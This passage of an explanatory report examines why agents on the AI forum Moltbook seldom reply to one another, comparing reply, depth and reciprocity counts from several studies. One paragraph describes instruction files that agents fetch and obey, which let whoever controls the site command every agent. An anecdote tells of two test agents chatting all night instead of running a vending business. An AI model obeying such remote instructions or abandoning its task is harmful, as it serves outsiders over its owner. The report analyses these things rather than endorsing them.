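# Extended exchanges and one-off replies among AI agents

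## What counts as a sustained exchange and how an agent comes to reply

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as sending an email or posting a comment, without a person approving each one. Since January 2026, agents have posted, commented and voted on Moltbook, a well-known forum of their own, while people look on. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most discussions there stop at the first layer of comments, and that most agents that post never join the discussion under their own post. Today's agents may be unable to keep up a conversation, or their software may simply not prompt them to. The difference matters to anyone who hopes that groups of agents will check each other's work, because an objection corrects an error only if some agent reads it and acts on it.

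### Two threads with six comments each

A thread is a post together with all the comments under it. For example, agent A might start two threads that each receive six comments. In the flat thread, six other agents each comment once on A's post, and none of them answers another. In the chain, agent B comments on the post, A answers B, and the two keep alternating until there are six comments. The threads are equal in activity, but only the chain is an exchange. Four measures can distinguish them.

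| Measure | Flat thread | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comments | 6 | 6 |
| Greatest depth | 1 | 6 |
| Reply incidence | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Reciprocity | 0 of 6 pairs | 1 of 1 pair (100%) |
| Returning comments | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 (83%) |

A comment's depth is its distance from the post. A direct reply to the post has depth 1, and a reply to that reply has depth 2. If a paper counts direct replies as depth 0, its depths for the same thread will be one lower.

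Reply incidence is the share of comments that receive at least one direct reply. In the chain, only the last comment goes unanswered. The count excludes the post itself, so a post can draw a thousand comments and still have a reply incidence of zero. A comment written minutes before data collection ends has had little time to receive a reply. In *Fast Response or Silence*, a study of Moltbook's first week, Eziz (2026) therefore calculates the share of comments that receive a reply within five minutes or within an hour, and leaves out unanswered comments observed for less time than that.

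Reciprocity is the share of connected pairs of agents in which each has replied to the other. In the flat thread, A answers none of the six commenters, so reciprocity is zero. Eziz counts pairs, while Zerhoudi and colleagues count directed links, so a mutual pair counts twice and a one-sided pair once. If R is the share of pairs that are mutual, the share of links that are mutual is 2R/(1+R), which is nearly twice R when R is small. For example, if 2% of pairs are mutual, 3.9% of directed links are mutual.

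An agent returns when it posts again, unprompted, in a thread where it has already taken part. "Unprompted" excludes conversations in which a person or an experimenter's program tells each agent when to post. Five of the chain's six comments are returns, because A had already taken part by writing the post and only B's first comment is from a newcomer. Eziz's version of the measure, "re-entry", does not count writing the post as taking part, so it also excludes A's first comment and gives four of six.

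How deep a thread goes depends partly on how often comments get replies. Eziz writes q for the chance that a comment gets a reply within a given time, and approximates the chance that a thread reaches depth K as q^(K−1). A thread six comments deep needs five successive replies after the first comment. That happens 59% of the time if q is 0.9, about 3% of the time if q is 0.5, and once in 100,000 if q is 0.1. The approximation is rough because it treats replies as independent, although two agents already in conversation may well be more likely to continue, and because it ignores the many comments in a wide thread from which a long chain could start. Still, it shows how a modest shortage of replies can nearly eliminate long threads.

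Eziz also splits q into two factors, the chance that a comment is ever answered and the chance that the answer comes in time. The first falls when an agent never returns to a thread and the second when it returns too rarely, so the two problems need different fixes.

These measures don't assess what the comments say. Two agents could trade compliments for six rounds and score the same as the chain. In Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls a test by the AI company Anthropic in which one agent ran a vending machine and another supervised it. Staff sometimes woke to find that the two had chatted all night about "eternal transcendence", which did nothing for the vending business. Deliberation needs replies that respond to what the other party said. Zerhoudi and colleagues test for this by classifying each comment's relation to its post as support, conflict,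 rephrasing or no argumentative relation. Conversely, six separate comments in the flat thread may each contain a sound objection, but no one responds to them.

### Moltbook and OpenClaw

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook in late January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Schlicht and his agent coded it as a place where bots could spend "SPARE TIME with their own kind". The design follows Reddit's. Posts sit in topic communities called submolts, comments nest under posts and under one another, and agents can vote up or down. People can read the site, but it gives them no button for posting. Programs post by sending requests through the site's API, a channel meant for software. As Alexander points out, an owner can still tell an agent what to write about or give it a finished text.

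The platform grew fast. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*. Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was acquiring the site, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents*. According to Cyprus Mail's *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026), the price is not public, and Schlicht and co-founder Ben Parr moved to Meta's AI research division. Moltbook was still running under Meta's ownership in late 2026. The data from Eziz and from Zerhoudi and colleagues end before the announcement, so they cover only the period when the founders ran the site.

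Moltbook hosts the forum, but the agents run on their owners' machines. Each runs inside a scaffold, which is the software that wakes the model, supplies its text, stores its notes and executes its actions. Many agents use OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold by the programmer Peter Steinberger. Moltbook took its name from Moltbot, an earlier name for OpenClaw. OpenClaw works as a personal assistant that its owner reaches through messaging apps, and most of what it does is unrelated to Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe three main parts: a gateway that manages connections and runs tools, skills, which are text files that explain how to do particular jobs, and the heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at intervals to run a checklist.

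An agent joins Moltbook through a skill. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, described the procedure in the site's first days. The owner sends the agent a link to a file called skill.md, which contains the commands for opening an account, reading and posting. The agent registers, and the owner confirms ownership with a post on X. The file also includes an instruction to add a Moltbook entry to the agent's own heartbeat checklist. From then on, the agent regularly fetches a second file, heartbeat.md, from Moltbook's server and follows whatever instructions it contains. Files like these, which the platform supplies and the agent reads and obeys, are instruction files. Willison considered the arrangement a security hole because anyone who controls the site can send orders to every agent that checks in. The site's operators can also change how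 thousands of agents behave by editing one page, and they edited it several times in the first weeks.

### One cycle of an agent

Suppose that agent B, the commenter in the chain, runs on OpenClaw with standard settings. Its cycle starts when the heartbeat fires, which happens every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic logins, according to the *Heartbeat* page of OpenClaw's documentation. The Moltbook entry in the checklist also sets a minimum time between visits to the forum. In the version that Willison copied in January, the minimum was four hours, so an agent waking every 30 minutes would skip Moltbook on seven of every eight wake-ups. In the version that Zerhoudi and colleagues quote, it is 30 minutes.

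These intervals determine how fast any conversation moves. If A and B visit equally often and each answers at every visit, one round trip takes one interval, no matter how their visits are staggered. The chain of six comments then takes three intervals, which is twelve hours on the January schedule and an hour and a half on the later one.

When the scaffold wakes, it assembles a text for the model from general instructions, stored notes, any session history, and the checklist. All of this has to fit into the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. The model reads the Moltbook entry in the checklist and issues a command to fetch heartbeat.md. The scaffold runs the command and adds the file to the text. The feed is fetched in the same way, and the model sees only what the scaffold has fetched from the site. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the agent then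 checks the feed, may comment or write a post of its own, and moves on.

On this visit, B's model writes a comment under A's post. The scaffold sends it, the agent records the time of the visit, and the turn ends. The model then stops running. If A answers ten seconds later, no part of B is checking the thread, so the answer stays on Moltbook's server until B fetches it on a later wake-up.

How much B retains until then depends on settings. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* states, "The model only remembers what gets saved to disk". By default, heartbeats run in the agent's main session with its earlier history, so the next wake-up usually includes a trace of the comment. However, OpenClaw starts a new session every day at four in the morning unless the owner changes the setting, and heartbeats do not prevent this reset. After it, B depends on persistent memory, meaning records that the scaffold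 stores and shows to the model in later sessions. The main memory file loads at the start of each session, and recent daily notes can load after a reset, but a comment on Moltbook appears in either only if something wrote it there. The default heartbeat prompt does not tell the agent to do so.

Owners also have a reason to leave out the history, because they pay for the tokens (word fragments) that the model processes. OpenClaw's isolatedSession setting gives every heartbeat a fresh session, which its documentation estimates cuts the text for each run from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. Hermes, another scaffold, offers the same choice through two separate features. According to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, a heartbeat continues the current conversation with full memory of it, whereas a scheduled job starts fresh each time.

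Zerhoudi and colleagues write that Moltbook agents have "no persistent memory across sessions". That is too sweeping for OpenClaw as its documentation described it in the autumn of 2026, but the agents in their data ran versions from February and March, and outsiders don't know how each owner had configured them. Some agents certainly did forget things. Alexander reports that one of the most popular early posts came from an agent that complained of forgetting things when its scaffold compressed old text, and that had registered a second Moltbook account after forgetting the first.

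### Where a second reply can fail

For the chain to reach its third comment, B has to come back and answer A. That can fail at five points.

1. The agent is not awake. Between heartbeats the model does not run. OpenClaw also skips scheduled wake-ups outside the active hours that an owner has set, and puts them off while the agent is busy with other work. Some owners simply switch the agent off and lose interest.

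2. The thread is not shown. B wakes, but the feed it fetches holds newer posts, and A's answer never enters the context window. Resurfacing would help: a notification, or a higher place in the feed, brings an old thread back to an agent's notice.

3. No record survives. The thread is in view, but B has lost every trace of having commented. It might recognise its own account name under the post. Otherwise it reads the discussion as a newcomer would, and any comment it adds continues the conversation only by accident.

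4. The checklist does not ask. Zerhoudi and colleagues propose that agents do whatever stands in the checklist they execute and neglect advice that stands in a reference document. If no step reads "answer those who replied to you", B may have the thread and the memory and still move on. OpenClaw's own default prompt leans the same way, with the line "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats". Its purpose is to stop agents from pestering their owners with stale business, but a half-finished discussion may look like stale business too.

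5. The model chooses something else. Everything is in place, and the model comments on a fresh post instead, or produces no reply because the matter seems closed. Sometimes that is the right call. Plenty of comments need no answer.

B returns only if the exchange gets past all five points in turn, which makes experiments harder to interpret. Suppose each point lets through 80% of cases, independently of the others. B then returns about 33% of the time, and perfectly fixing any one point raises this only to 41%. If one point lets nothing through, fixing the other four has no effect. So if agents are given better memory and reply no more often, memory may still matter, because the thread may never have reached them.

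### Four candidate explanations

Four competing explanations for why agents rarely send a second reply place the main cause at different points in the cycle. The scaffold explanation is that the timer, feed and checklist give an agent no occasion to return to a conversation, regardless of its model's ability to continue it. The incentive explanation is that neither the agent nor its owner gains anything from a second reply, while new posts and first comments at least bring visibility. The context and memory explanation is that the agent loses the conversation, because the text no longer fits in the context window or because no record of it persists. The training explanation is that developers mostly use single-turn training, which scores a model on its next reply and not on how the conversation develops, so the model never learns to keep one going.

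Records from a live platform cannot easily show which point failed, because a thread that ends after one comment looks the same in each case. Eziz favours limited attention to old threads as the explanation for the first-week data, but adds that the platform's ranking of posts, moderators' limits, or agents running in scheduled batches could have produced the same pattern.

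## Counts of replies, thread depth and returning authors on agent platforms

Moltbook's records show how often agents stop after one comment, though they may not show why. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, made the earliest count, from the site's first three and a half days. The dataset in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) runs to 4 February, as does Eziz's. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 40 days of activity, and Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, collected 61. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, to the end of July, and De Marzo, Marin and Garcia revised their paper in October with data up to the 6th of that month.

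| Study | Data run to | Comments | Main result on replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 31 January | 115,031 | 6.5% of comments get a reply; greatest depth 5 |
| Li and colleagues | 4 February | 496,921 | 4 replies to comments per 100 comments |
| Eziz | 4 February | 223,316 | 9.6% of comments get a reply; greatest depth 5 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | 6.7 million | 85.6% of commented threads are flat |
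| Ayan | 29 March | 11.2 million | 93.4% of comments reply directly to the post |
| Di Ciocco and colleagues | 31 July | 17.7 million | More one-way commenting than on early Reddit |
| De Marzo, Marin and Garcia | 6 October | 19.6 million | In threads of 25–99 comments, median greatest depth is 3 |

In all the studies from the first two months, replies to comments are rare. Ayan found that 6.6% of comments are replies to other comments. If each reply answers exactly one comment, at most 6.6% of comments can have received a reply.

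In the site's first days, 94.6% of posts in Holtz's data drew at least one comment, and the average post drew 7.7 direct comments. The share of posts with any comment later fell to 40.4% in the data of Zerhoudi and colleagues and 28.0% in Ayan's, after accounts had flooded the site with token-minting posts that need no reply. Even on posts that drew comments, the commenters mostly did not reply to one another.

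Every agent in these studies was on Moltbook, so the counts can't separate agents' general habits from the effects of that site's feed and instruction files.

### Whether a reply comes and how fast

Eziz found that agents rarely replied to comments in the first week, but when they did, they replied almost at once. Half of the replies came within 4.55 seconds, 88% within 30 seconds and 98% within five minutes.

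Eziz's split of q, the chance of a timely reply, shows which of these two facts limits conversation. If π is the chance that a reply ever comes and φ the chance that it then comes in time,

q = πφ.

About 9.61% of comments get a reply (π), and 98.06% of those replies arrive within five minutes (φ), so 9.42% of comments get a reply within five minutes (q). If every late reply arrived in time, q would rise only to 9.6%. If every comment got a reply at current speeds, q would rise to 98%. Eziz calculates that the possible gain from more replies is about 476 times the possible gain from faster ones. Raising π by one percentage point adds 0.98 points to q, while raising φ by one point adds less than 0.1.

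The share of comments that get a reply affects the chance of reaching a given depth more than reply speed does, and the difference grows with depth. If that share is q, the chance of reaching depth K is approximately q^(K−1). The chance of reaching depth 4 is therefore about q³, so doubling q multiplies it by eight, while making each reply a few seconds faster barely changes it.

Eziz concludes that a site like this should work on resurfacing old threads before it works on memory. The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that memory only makes replies faster. An agent that has lost every record of a conversation may never answer, in which case better memory would raise π. The figures therefore support anything that produces more replies, but they don't show whether notifications or memory would do that better.

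An agent that wakes every 30 minutes, let alone every four hours, will almost never wake within five seconds of a comment. An agent that replies that quickly must already have been running, either partway through a visit or because its owner runs it without pauses. Two of Eziz's counts also suggest that few replies come from a post's author returning to answer a commenter. When a post's author answers a commenter, the two form a mutual pair, because the commenter has already replied to the author. Eziz found 21,430 comments with replies but only 1,621 mutual pairs. Unless those pairs traded a great many replies each, most answers came from a third agent or from the commenter itself, since Eziz's definition does not exclude an agent's replies to its own comments.

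Reply rates also differed between types of community, which Eziz sorted by keywords in their names. In the social and casual group, which includes the catch-all community "general" and holds 85% of the comments, 11% of comments got a reply. The share was lowest in communities on philosophy (1.8%) and on building and programming (1.7%), where replies were also slower, with medians of about 100 seconds. Of the comments from accounts that their owners had claimed, 19% got replies, compared with 9% of those from other accounts. Eziz treats this difference as exploratory because many comments come from the same threads and authors.

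Studies differ more on how quickly replies arrive than on how often posts receive them. Zerhoudi and colleagues report a median of 55 seconds before a post's first comment, and Ayan reports 18.5 minutes, although Ayan's study period includes all of theirs.

### How deep threads go

The average commented thread in Eziz's data has 5.57 direct comments on the post. Each of those draws 0.153 replies on average, and each of those replies draws 0.008 replies of its own. Multiplying layer by layer gives the size of a thread:

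- depth 1: 5.57 comments
- depth 2: 5.57 × 0.153 = 0.85 comments
- depth 3: 0.85 × 0.008 = 0.007 comments

Comments at all depths add up to 6.43 per thread, which matches the average that Eziz measured directly. At that rate, a thousand threads would hold 5,570 comments at depth 1, about 850 at depth 2 and seven at depth 3. Of the 34,730 threads in the data, about two reached depth 5.

The approximation q^(K−1) underestimates how many threads reach depth 2 because it ignores the number of comments in a thread. With q at 0.094, it predicts that 9% of threads reach depth 2 and 0.9% reach depth 3. The mean greatest depth is 1.38 and almost no thread goes past 2, so about 38% actually reach depth 2. If a thread has 5.57 comments and each has a 9.6% chance of a reply, the chance that at least one gets a reply is 1 − 0.904^5.57, or about 43%.

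At depth 3, the approximation instead predicts too many threads. Only 0.13% of threads get that far, about a seventh of the predicted share, because comments at depth 2 draw replies at roughly a twentieth of the rate of comments at depth 1. In the first week, replies almost never received replies of their own. This pattern would appear if agents never came back to see who had answered them, or if the feed hid nested replies.

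Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 85.6% of commented threads were flat and 0.5% reached depth 3. In Eziz's data, about 62% were flat. The larger flat share could reflect small threads rather than agents having become less responsive. The median thread in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data has two commenters, and if each comment has a 9.6% chance of a reply, a thread with only two comments stays flat 82% of the time.

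De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that only 13.2% of threads were flat, but they examined the shape only of threads with 25 to 99 comments. Few threads that large would be completely flat even if agents ignored more than nine comments in ten. At a reply incidence of 9.6%, a thread of 25 comments would stay flat only 8% of the time.

The depth figure from De Marzo, Marin and Garcia is better evidence of change. At the first week's rates, a thread of 25 comments would contain on average 0.03 comments at depth 3, and a thread of 99 would contain 0.1, so at most about one large thread in ten would reach that depth. De Marzo and colleagues found a median greatest depth of 3, which means at least half reached it. Large threads may always have differed from the average, but De Marzo and colleagues also report that the distribution of depths had a single peak at launch and has two in the longer dataset.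 Replies to replies therefore seem to have become more common in large threads after the launch. The study compares the timing of comments across months but not their depth, so it is unclear when the change happened or whether it has continued.

Even these threads mostly grow wider rather than deeper. Maximum depth rises roughly as the number of comments to the power 0.1, and the size of the widest layer as the power 1.1. A thread with ten times as many comments is about 1.26 times as deep and more than ten times as wide, and few threads go deeper than level 7. The analysis of shape excludes posts with 100 or more comments, so the largest threads could be different. Those posts make up only 0.49% of all posts but hold about 62% of all comments.

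### Authors who do not return

In the chain of six comments from the previous section, A wrote the post and then kept answering B. This is uncommon on Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the post's author was absent from the comments in 91.4% of the 519,297 threads that had any. For Reddit, they cite earlier research in which authors take part in 30–40% of their own threads. The Moltbook figure is a share of threads, not agents, so an agent that never returns to its posts is counted once for each post that received comments.

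Some of these authors never comment. Of the 183,565 agents that posted or commented in six months of data from Di Ciocco and colleagues, 45,507 wrote at least one comment, and the rest, about three quarters, only posted. Many of those accounts existed to mint tokens, so it makes little sense to ask why they didn't return to a discussion.

Agents sometimes comment repeatedly in a thread, usually under another agent's post. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 58,747 cases in which an agent other than the post's author wrote five or more comments in a thread, and 4,954 in which the author did. They call the first group "hijacker monologues". They also report that in 39.5% of threads, a single agent other than the author wrote more than half of the comments. This is a weaker sign of hijacking, because a thread meets the definition if its only comment is from such an agent.

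On average, 19.5% of the comments in Eziz's threads came from agents that had already commented in the same thread. The median thread lasted only about two and a half minutes, and an agent on a standard timer would not have visited twice in that time. Most of the repeat comments must therefore come from agents that wrote several comments in one visit, or from programs that run continuously. The 19.5% figure is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent picks up a conversation after its model has stopped and started again.

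De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that most posts stop receiving comments within a few hours, so an agent that returns later will often find that the discussion has ended. They also found that a thread's rate of growth is roughly inversely proportional to its age. The pattern was much the same in every month from February to August. Earlier researchers found a similar decay on Twitter, so agents are not unusual in preferring new posts.

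### Why estimates of reciprocity differ

Published figures for reciprocity on Moltbook range from 1% to 19.7%. They differ partly because Eziz counts pairs of agents, while the other studies count directed links. The last column of the table shows every figure converted to pairs.

| Study | Published figure | What counts as a connection | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 19.7% of links | A reply to a post or comment in any thread | 10.9% |
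| Li and colleagues | 12.9% of links | A reply to a post or comment in any thread | 6.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 3.3% of links | An interaction in any thread | 1.7% |
| Ayan | 2.7% of links | A comment on a post, in any thread | 1.4% |
| Eziz | 1.0% of pairs | A reply to a post or comment within one thread | 1.0% |

A more important difference between the definitions is whether they combine threads. Suppose B comments on A's post on Monday, and A comments on an unrelated post by B on Tuesday. Holtz combines all threads into one network, so A and B form a mutual pair. Eziz treats each thread separately and counts two one-sided pairs. The agents have noticed each other but haven't had a conversation, and only Eziz's measure reflects that.

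Ayan's measure has the opposite fault. It counts a connection only when an agent comments on another agent's post. In the chain of six comments, A replies only to B's comments and never comments on a post by B, so the chain would score zero. Two agents that each left one comment under the other's post would score 100%.

Differences in units and definitions do not fully explain the gap between Holtz, Li and colleagues, and Zerhoudi and colleagues, who all combine threads. Holtz found that 10.9% of pairs were mutual over three and a half days, Li and colleagues found 6.9% over about a week, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found 1.7% over 40 days. The decline is probably due to growth in the number of agents, from about 6,000 in Holtz's network to over 120,000 in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data. Newcomers that post a few times and then stop add many one-sided links and few mutual ones.

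Reciprocity in Ayan's study stays close to 2.7% in every week, including the launch week, which is some evidence against a simple decline. However, Ayan's definition of reciprocity could have hidden an early burst of authors answering their commenters. Such answers could account for many of the 6,899 mutual pairs in Holtz's data, which contain roughly 8,000 replies to comments.

Eziz's low figure doesn't rule out that early burst either. The archive Eziz used has a gap in its comments, and almost 99% of them date from 2 to 4 February, after Holtz had stopped collecting. The first few thousand agents may have answered each other fairly often, and such replies may have become rarer within days as more agents joined. Eziz's 1% is the most relevant number for whether two agents hold a conversation, but it covers barely three days.

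### Comparisons with people

Eziz applied the same measures to 1,104 commented threads from the same days in six Reddit communities, most of them about programming, data or AI. On Reddit, 36.2% of comments got a reply, against 9.6% on Moltbook, and maximum thread depth averaged 2.17, against 1.38. The median Reddit reply took 39 minutes, about 500 times as long as on Moltbook, and one in ten took more than nine hours. Reddit threads went deeper even though people replied more slowly, as the split between π and φ would suggest.

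For a fairer comparison, Eziz paired Moltbook and Reddit threads with the same broad topic, the same hour of posting and a similar number of comments in the first half hour. Across the 813 pairs, the Moltbook thread had on average 7.7 fewer comments and 5 fewer participants, ended 8.6 hours sooner and was 1.19 levels shallower. The difference in depth is larger than the 0.79 levels in the full samples. One probable reason is that the Reddit communities are mostly technical, so matching selects the kind of Moltbook thread in which replies are rarest. Only 22 of the 1,841 comments in the matched Moltbook threads got a reply. The pairs cover 2.3% of Moltbook's threads, and Eziz offers them as context, not as proof that agents cause the difference.

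*Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026), a smaller study, compares gossip threads, meaning threads that pass judgement on someone who is absent. It covers 85 from Moltbook and 169 from PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board used by people. The Moltbook threads contain 239 on-topic replies (2.8 per thread) and the PTT threads 2,106 (12.5 per thread). In 24 of the Moltbook threads, only the original poster wrote anything on topic, which happened in none of the PTT threads. Still, one Moltbook post about an absent agent drew fourteen substantive turns, with each responder adding another charge against the agent.

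Di Ciocco and colleagues chose a different human baseline, Reddit between January and July 2008. Reddit had just let its users create their own communities, so the two sites were at a similar stage. The researchers drew a network in which an arrow runs from each commenter to the author of the post or comment they replied to. They then sorted every connected group of three users into one of 13 possible patterns of arrows.

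One pattern was more prominent on Moltbook than on Reddit. In it, an agent comments on two others, who neither reply nor interact with each other. Most of the other patterns were more common on Reddit, including chains, in which one user comments on a second who comments on a third, and groups in which at least two users answer each other. Di Ciocco and colleagues conclude that Moltbook's agents broadcast, while Reddit's users exchange ideas.

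The result fits the low reciprocity in the other studies, but it reflects the typical agent less than it might seem to. An agent that comments on ten authors who have no other contact creates 45 groups of the one-way kind, while one that comments on a thousand creates nearly 500,000. A few very active commenters can therefore dominate the count and, because the 13 shares must add up to 100%, lower all the other shares. Moltbook has more such commenters than early Reddit had, or busier ones. Agents that commented at all averaged 390 comments each, compared with 62 per commenter on early Reddit.

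The comments are also spread unevenly over the six months. Ayan had already collected 11.2 million by the end of March, nearly two thirds of the number that Di Ciocco and colleagues had by the end of July. Their comparison therefore mostly describes Moltbook's first two months, and agents could have begun to answer each other more by the summer without changing the result much.

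## How bots, token posts and missing data affect the counts

The counts in the previous section include posts that need no answer, comments from simple scripts, and agents that people steered by hand. They also omit comments that researchers could not download. Some of these problems make agents look less conversational than they are, and others make them look more so. For most of them, simple arithmetic is enough to put an upper limit on the effect.

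### Token posts

Ayan classified 62.8% of Moltbook's posts as token operations, most of them short machine-readable commands in a format called MBC-20. Outside developers adapted the format from a Bitcoin standard. A typical command claims 100 units of a token called CLAW, and a program outside Moltbook reads it and credits the account. Of all agents that posted, 63.7% wrote only token posts and 3.7% wrote both token posts and other posts.

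These posts make Moltbook look more silent than it is. Only 8.2% of them drew a comment, compared with 61.3% of ordinary posts, so the overall figure of 28.0% describes neither kind. Ayan also argues that token posts explain much of the shallowness and low reciprocity in earlier studies. For depth, the paper's own numbers don't support this. Few comments sit under token posts, and 83.7% sit under ordinary ones. Of all comments, 6.6% are nested, meaning that they reply to another comment. Even if every nested comment were under an ordinary post, the nested share there would be only

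6.6 / 83.7 = 7.9%.

At least 92% of comments under ordinary posts therefore reply directly to the post.

Ayan reports depth only for all comments together, so the depth for ordinary posts is unknown. The overall depth figures conflict. If 6.6% of comments are at depth 2 or more, the mean depth must be at least 1.066, but Ayan gives 1.03, which means at most 3% of comments could be nested. Ayan also gives one reciprocity figure, 2.69%, but attributes it to all comments in one place and to ordinary posts in another.

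Threads were already shallow before most of the token posts appeared. In Holtz's data, which end on 31 January, 93.5% of comments received no reply. In the same data, 94.6% of posts had at least one comment, so token posts made up at most 6% of all posts if they drew comments as rarely then as they did later.

Token posts account for about 18% of the commented threads in Ayan's data. Even if the same share applied to Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, and every token thread was flat and had an absent author, at least 82% of the ordinary threads would be flat and almost 90% would have an absent author.

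### Scripts and copied messages

Holtz found that 34.1% of messages in the first days were exact copies of other messages. Several of the most common were cryptocurrency ads. Holtz attributes 16.1% of messages to seven templates, but the counts listed for them add up to about 7.5%. Copied comments lower reply incidence if agents ignore them. If every copy was a comment and none received a reply, reply incidence among the remaining comments would be 10.5% instead of 6.5%.

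In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) traced 32.4% of 405,707 comments to four accounts. Almost all of their comments with readable timestamps date from 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that one operator was running a script. In Li's data, 6.2% of comments are nested, and removing the four accounts would raise that share to 9.2% at most.

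The 32.4% is a share of Li's sample and probably not of the site's traffic. Ayan's larger dataset has 4.4 million comments for 5 February alone, and the 131,399 comments Li attributes to the four accounts would be about 3% of that total. The data from Holtz and Eziz end before the flood.

Flooding had a larger effect on the longer datasets. In Ayan's dataset, 3,504 posts (0.16%) hold 52.8% of all comments, mostly short formulaic replies from a few bots. If those threads contain no nested comments, 14.0% of the comments in the remaining threads are nested, about twice the share for the whole dataset.

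De Marzo, Marin and Garcia removed flooded threads before they measured depth. They dropped posts with at least five comments if fewer than half of the comments had unique text, or if there was less than one commenter for every five comments. This removed 0.8% of posts and about half of all stored comments. The second rule also removes any genuine conversation between two agents that passes ten comments, so the study can't show how common such conversations are. It probably removed few of them, at least early on, because exchanges in which two agents replied to each other averaged only 2.09 comments in Eziz's data.

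Scripts can also inflate the counts. In Eziz's data, 88% of replies arrived within 30 seconds. If scripts wrote all of them, only 1.1% of comments got a reply from anything else. This assumption is extreme, because an agent partway through a visit can reply just as quickly. Still, removing automated accounts would not necessarily make Moltbook look more conversational.

### Human steering

Li mainly wanted to separate agents that act on their own from agents whose owners tell them when to post. An agent on a heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person's prompts come at irregular times. Li measures regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Four intervals of 4 hours give 0. Intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but give 1.3. Li classes agents below 0.5 as autonomous and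 agents above 1.0 as human-influenced.

The first version of the paper, dated 7 February, classed 26.5% of agents as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. Li completed a revision five days later that covered a longer period and required more posts per agent. It classed 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced. Both versions leave out most agents because those agents posted too rarely.

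An agent can post at irregular times without any human involvement. One that wakes every four hours and posts on a random half of its visits scores about 0.7 on Li's measure, which is in the ambiguous range. Moltbook also shortened the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes during Li's observation period, on 5 February according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. An agent that posted on schedule at every visit for 40 hours before the change and 40 hours after it would score about 1.2, and Li's method would class it as human-influenced.

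Li checked the classification against other signs of human involvement. In the first version, irregular agents were more likely to have owners with no followers and to post promotional text. In the revision, neither content nor ownership was related to timing. The main remaining evidence was that Li found irregular agents returned first after a shutdown of about 44 hours. However, Li's start and end times for the shutdown are 68 hours apart, and Eziz's archive of the same week has no break in posts longer than 11.2 hours. Li's labels are too uncertain to use for correcting the counts.

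Li also reports that human influence fades within about one reply. The first version gives a half-life of 0.65 levels of depth, which would leave about a third of the influence after one level and an eighth after two. But Li fitted the half-life to text features such as length, and replies are shorter than posts whether or not a human influenced the agent that started the thread. Average length fell from 108 words in the post to 19 words two levels down in threads started by human-influenced agents, and from 113 to 22 in threads started by autonomous ones. The half-life is therefore weak evidence of how quickly human influence fades. The revision gives separate half-lives of 0.58 for human-influenced threads and 0.72 for autonomous ones, based on only 267 threads.

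Owners could push the counts in either direction by having an agent post once and leave or by having it answer every commenter. Some owners also run many agents. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz that found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered agents. Several agents replying to one another may therefore be one person's work, which would make the site look more conversational than it is.

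### Missing comments

Moltbook's API returns at most 100 comments per request, so researchers need several requests to collect a large thread. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports that requests for later pages of busy threads could return the same top comments again, and that many replies pointed to comments missing from the data. The study therefore does not reconstruct full threads. Holtz worked with an earlier limit of 1,000 comments per post, which few posts reached. Ayan requested comments in several sort orders and captured 78.8% of the site's reported total. De Marzo and colleagues measured depth only in threads with fewer than 100 comments, which a single request returns in full.

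A missing reply can make a thread look shallower and a mutual pair look one-sided. Ayan's crawl lost comments mostly in threads with thousands of them, where flat bot comments dominate, so the measured nested share is probably too high. If the crawl had instead lost comments at random, and each agent in a mutual pair had commented once on the other's post, measured reciprocity would be about 79% of the true value. The published 2.7% would then correspond to a true value of about 3.4%.

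A fault in the field that records which comment a reply answers would be more serious, because it would make nested comments look like direct replies. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) reports that this field is filled for about 5.7% of 10.7 million comments, close to Ayan's nested share. The agreement is only weak evidence that the field is reliable, because both datasets come from the same platform. Author names are also missing from 39% of comments in Li's revision, which makes reciprocity harder to detect.

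Eziz's archive has no comments for 41.7 hours, from the morning of 31 January to early on 2 February. It has 38,166 posts from that period, so the archive probably failed to record comments while the site kept running. When Eziz recalculated the results using only comments from after the gap, reply incidence was 9.7% instead of 9.6%, and the median reply time was unchanged.

Eziz also tried excluding comments from the 6 hours and then the 24 hours before the gap. These checks add nothing, because the archive has less than three hours of comments before the gap and either exclusion removes them all. Only 1.05% of those 2,856 comments got a reply, with a median wait of more than eight minutes. Holtz, whose data cover those first days much more fully, found 6.5%. The gap therefore does little to distort Eziz's results for 2 to 4 February, but those results may not describe the whole first week.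 They also give busy threads a lot of weight, and reply incidence fell to 7.2% when Eziz used only one comment from each thread.

### Which human forum to compare with

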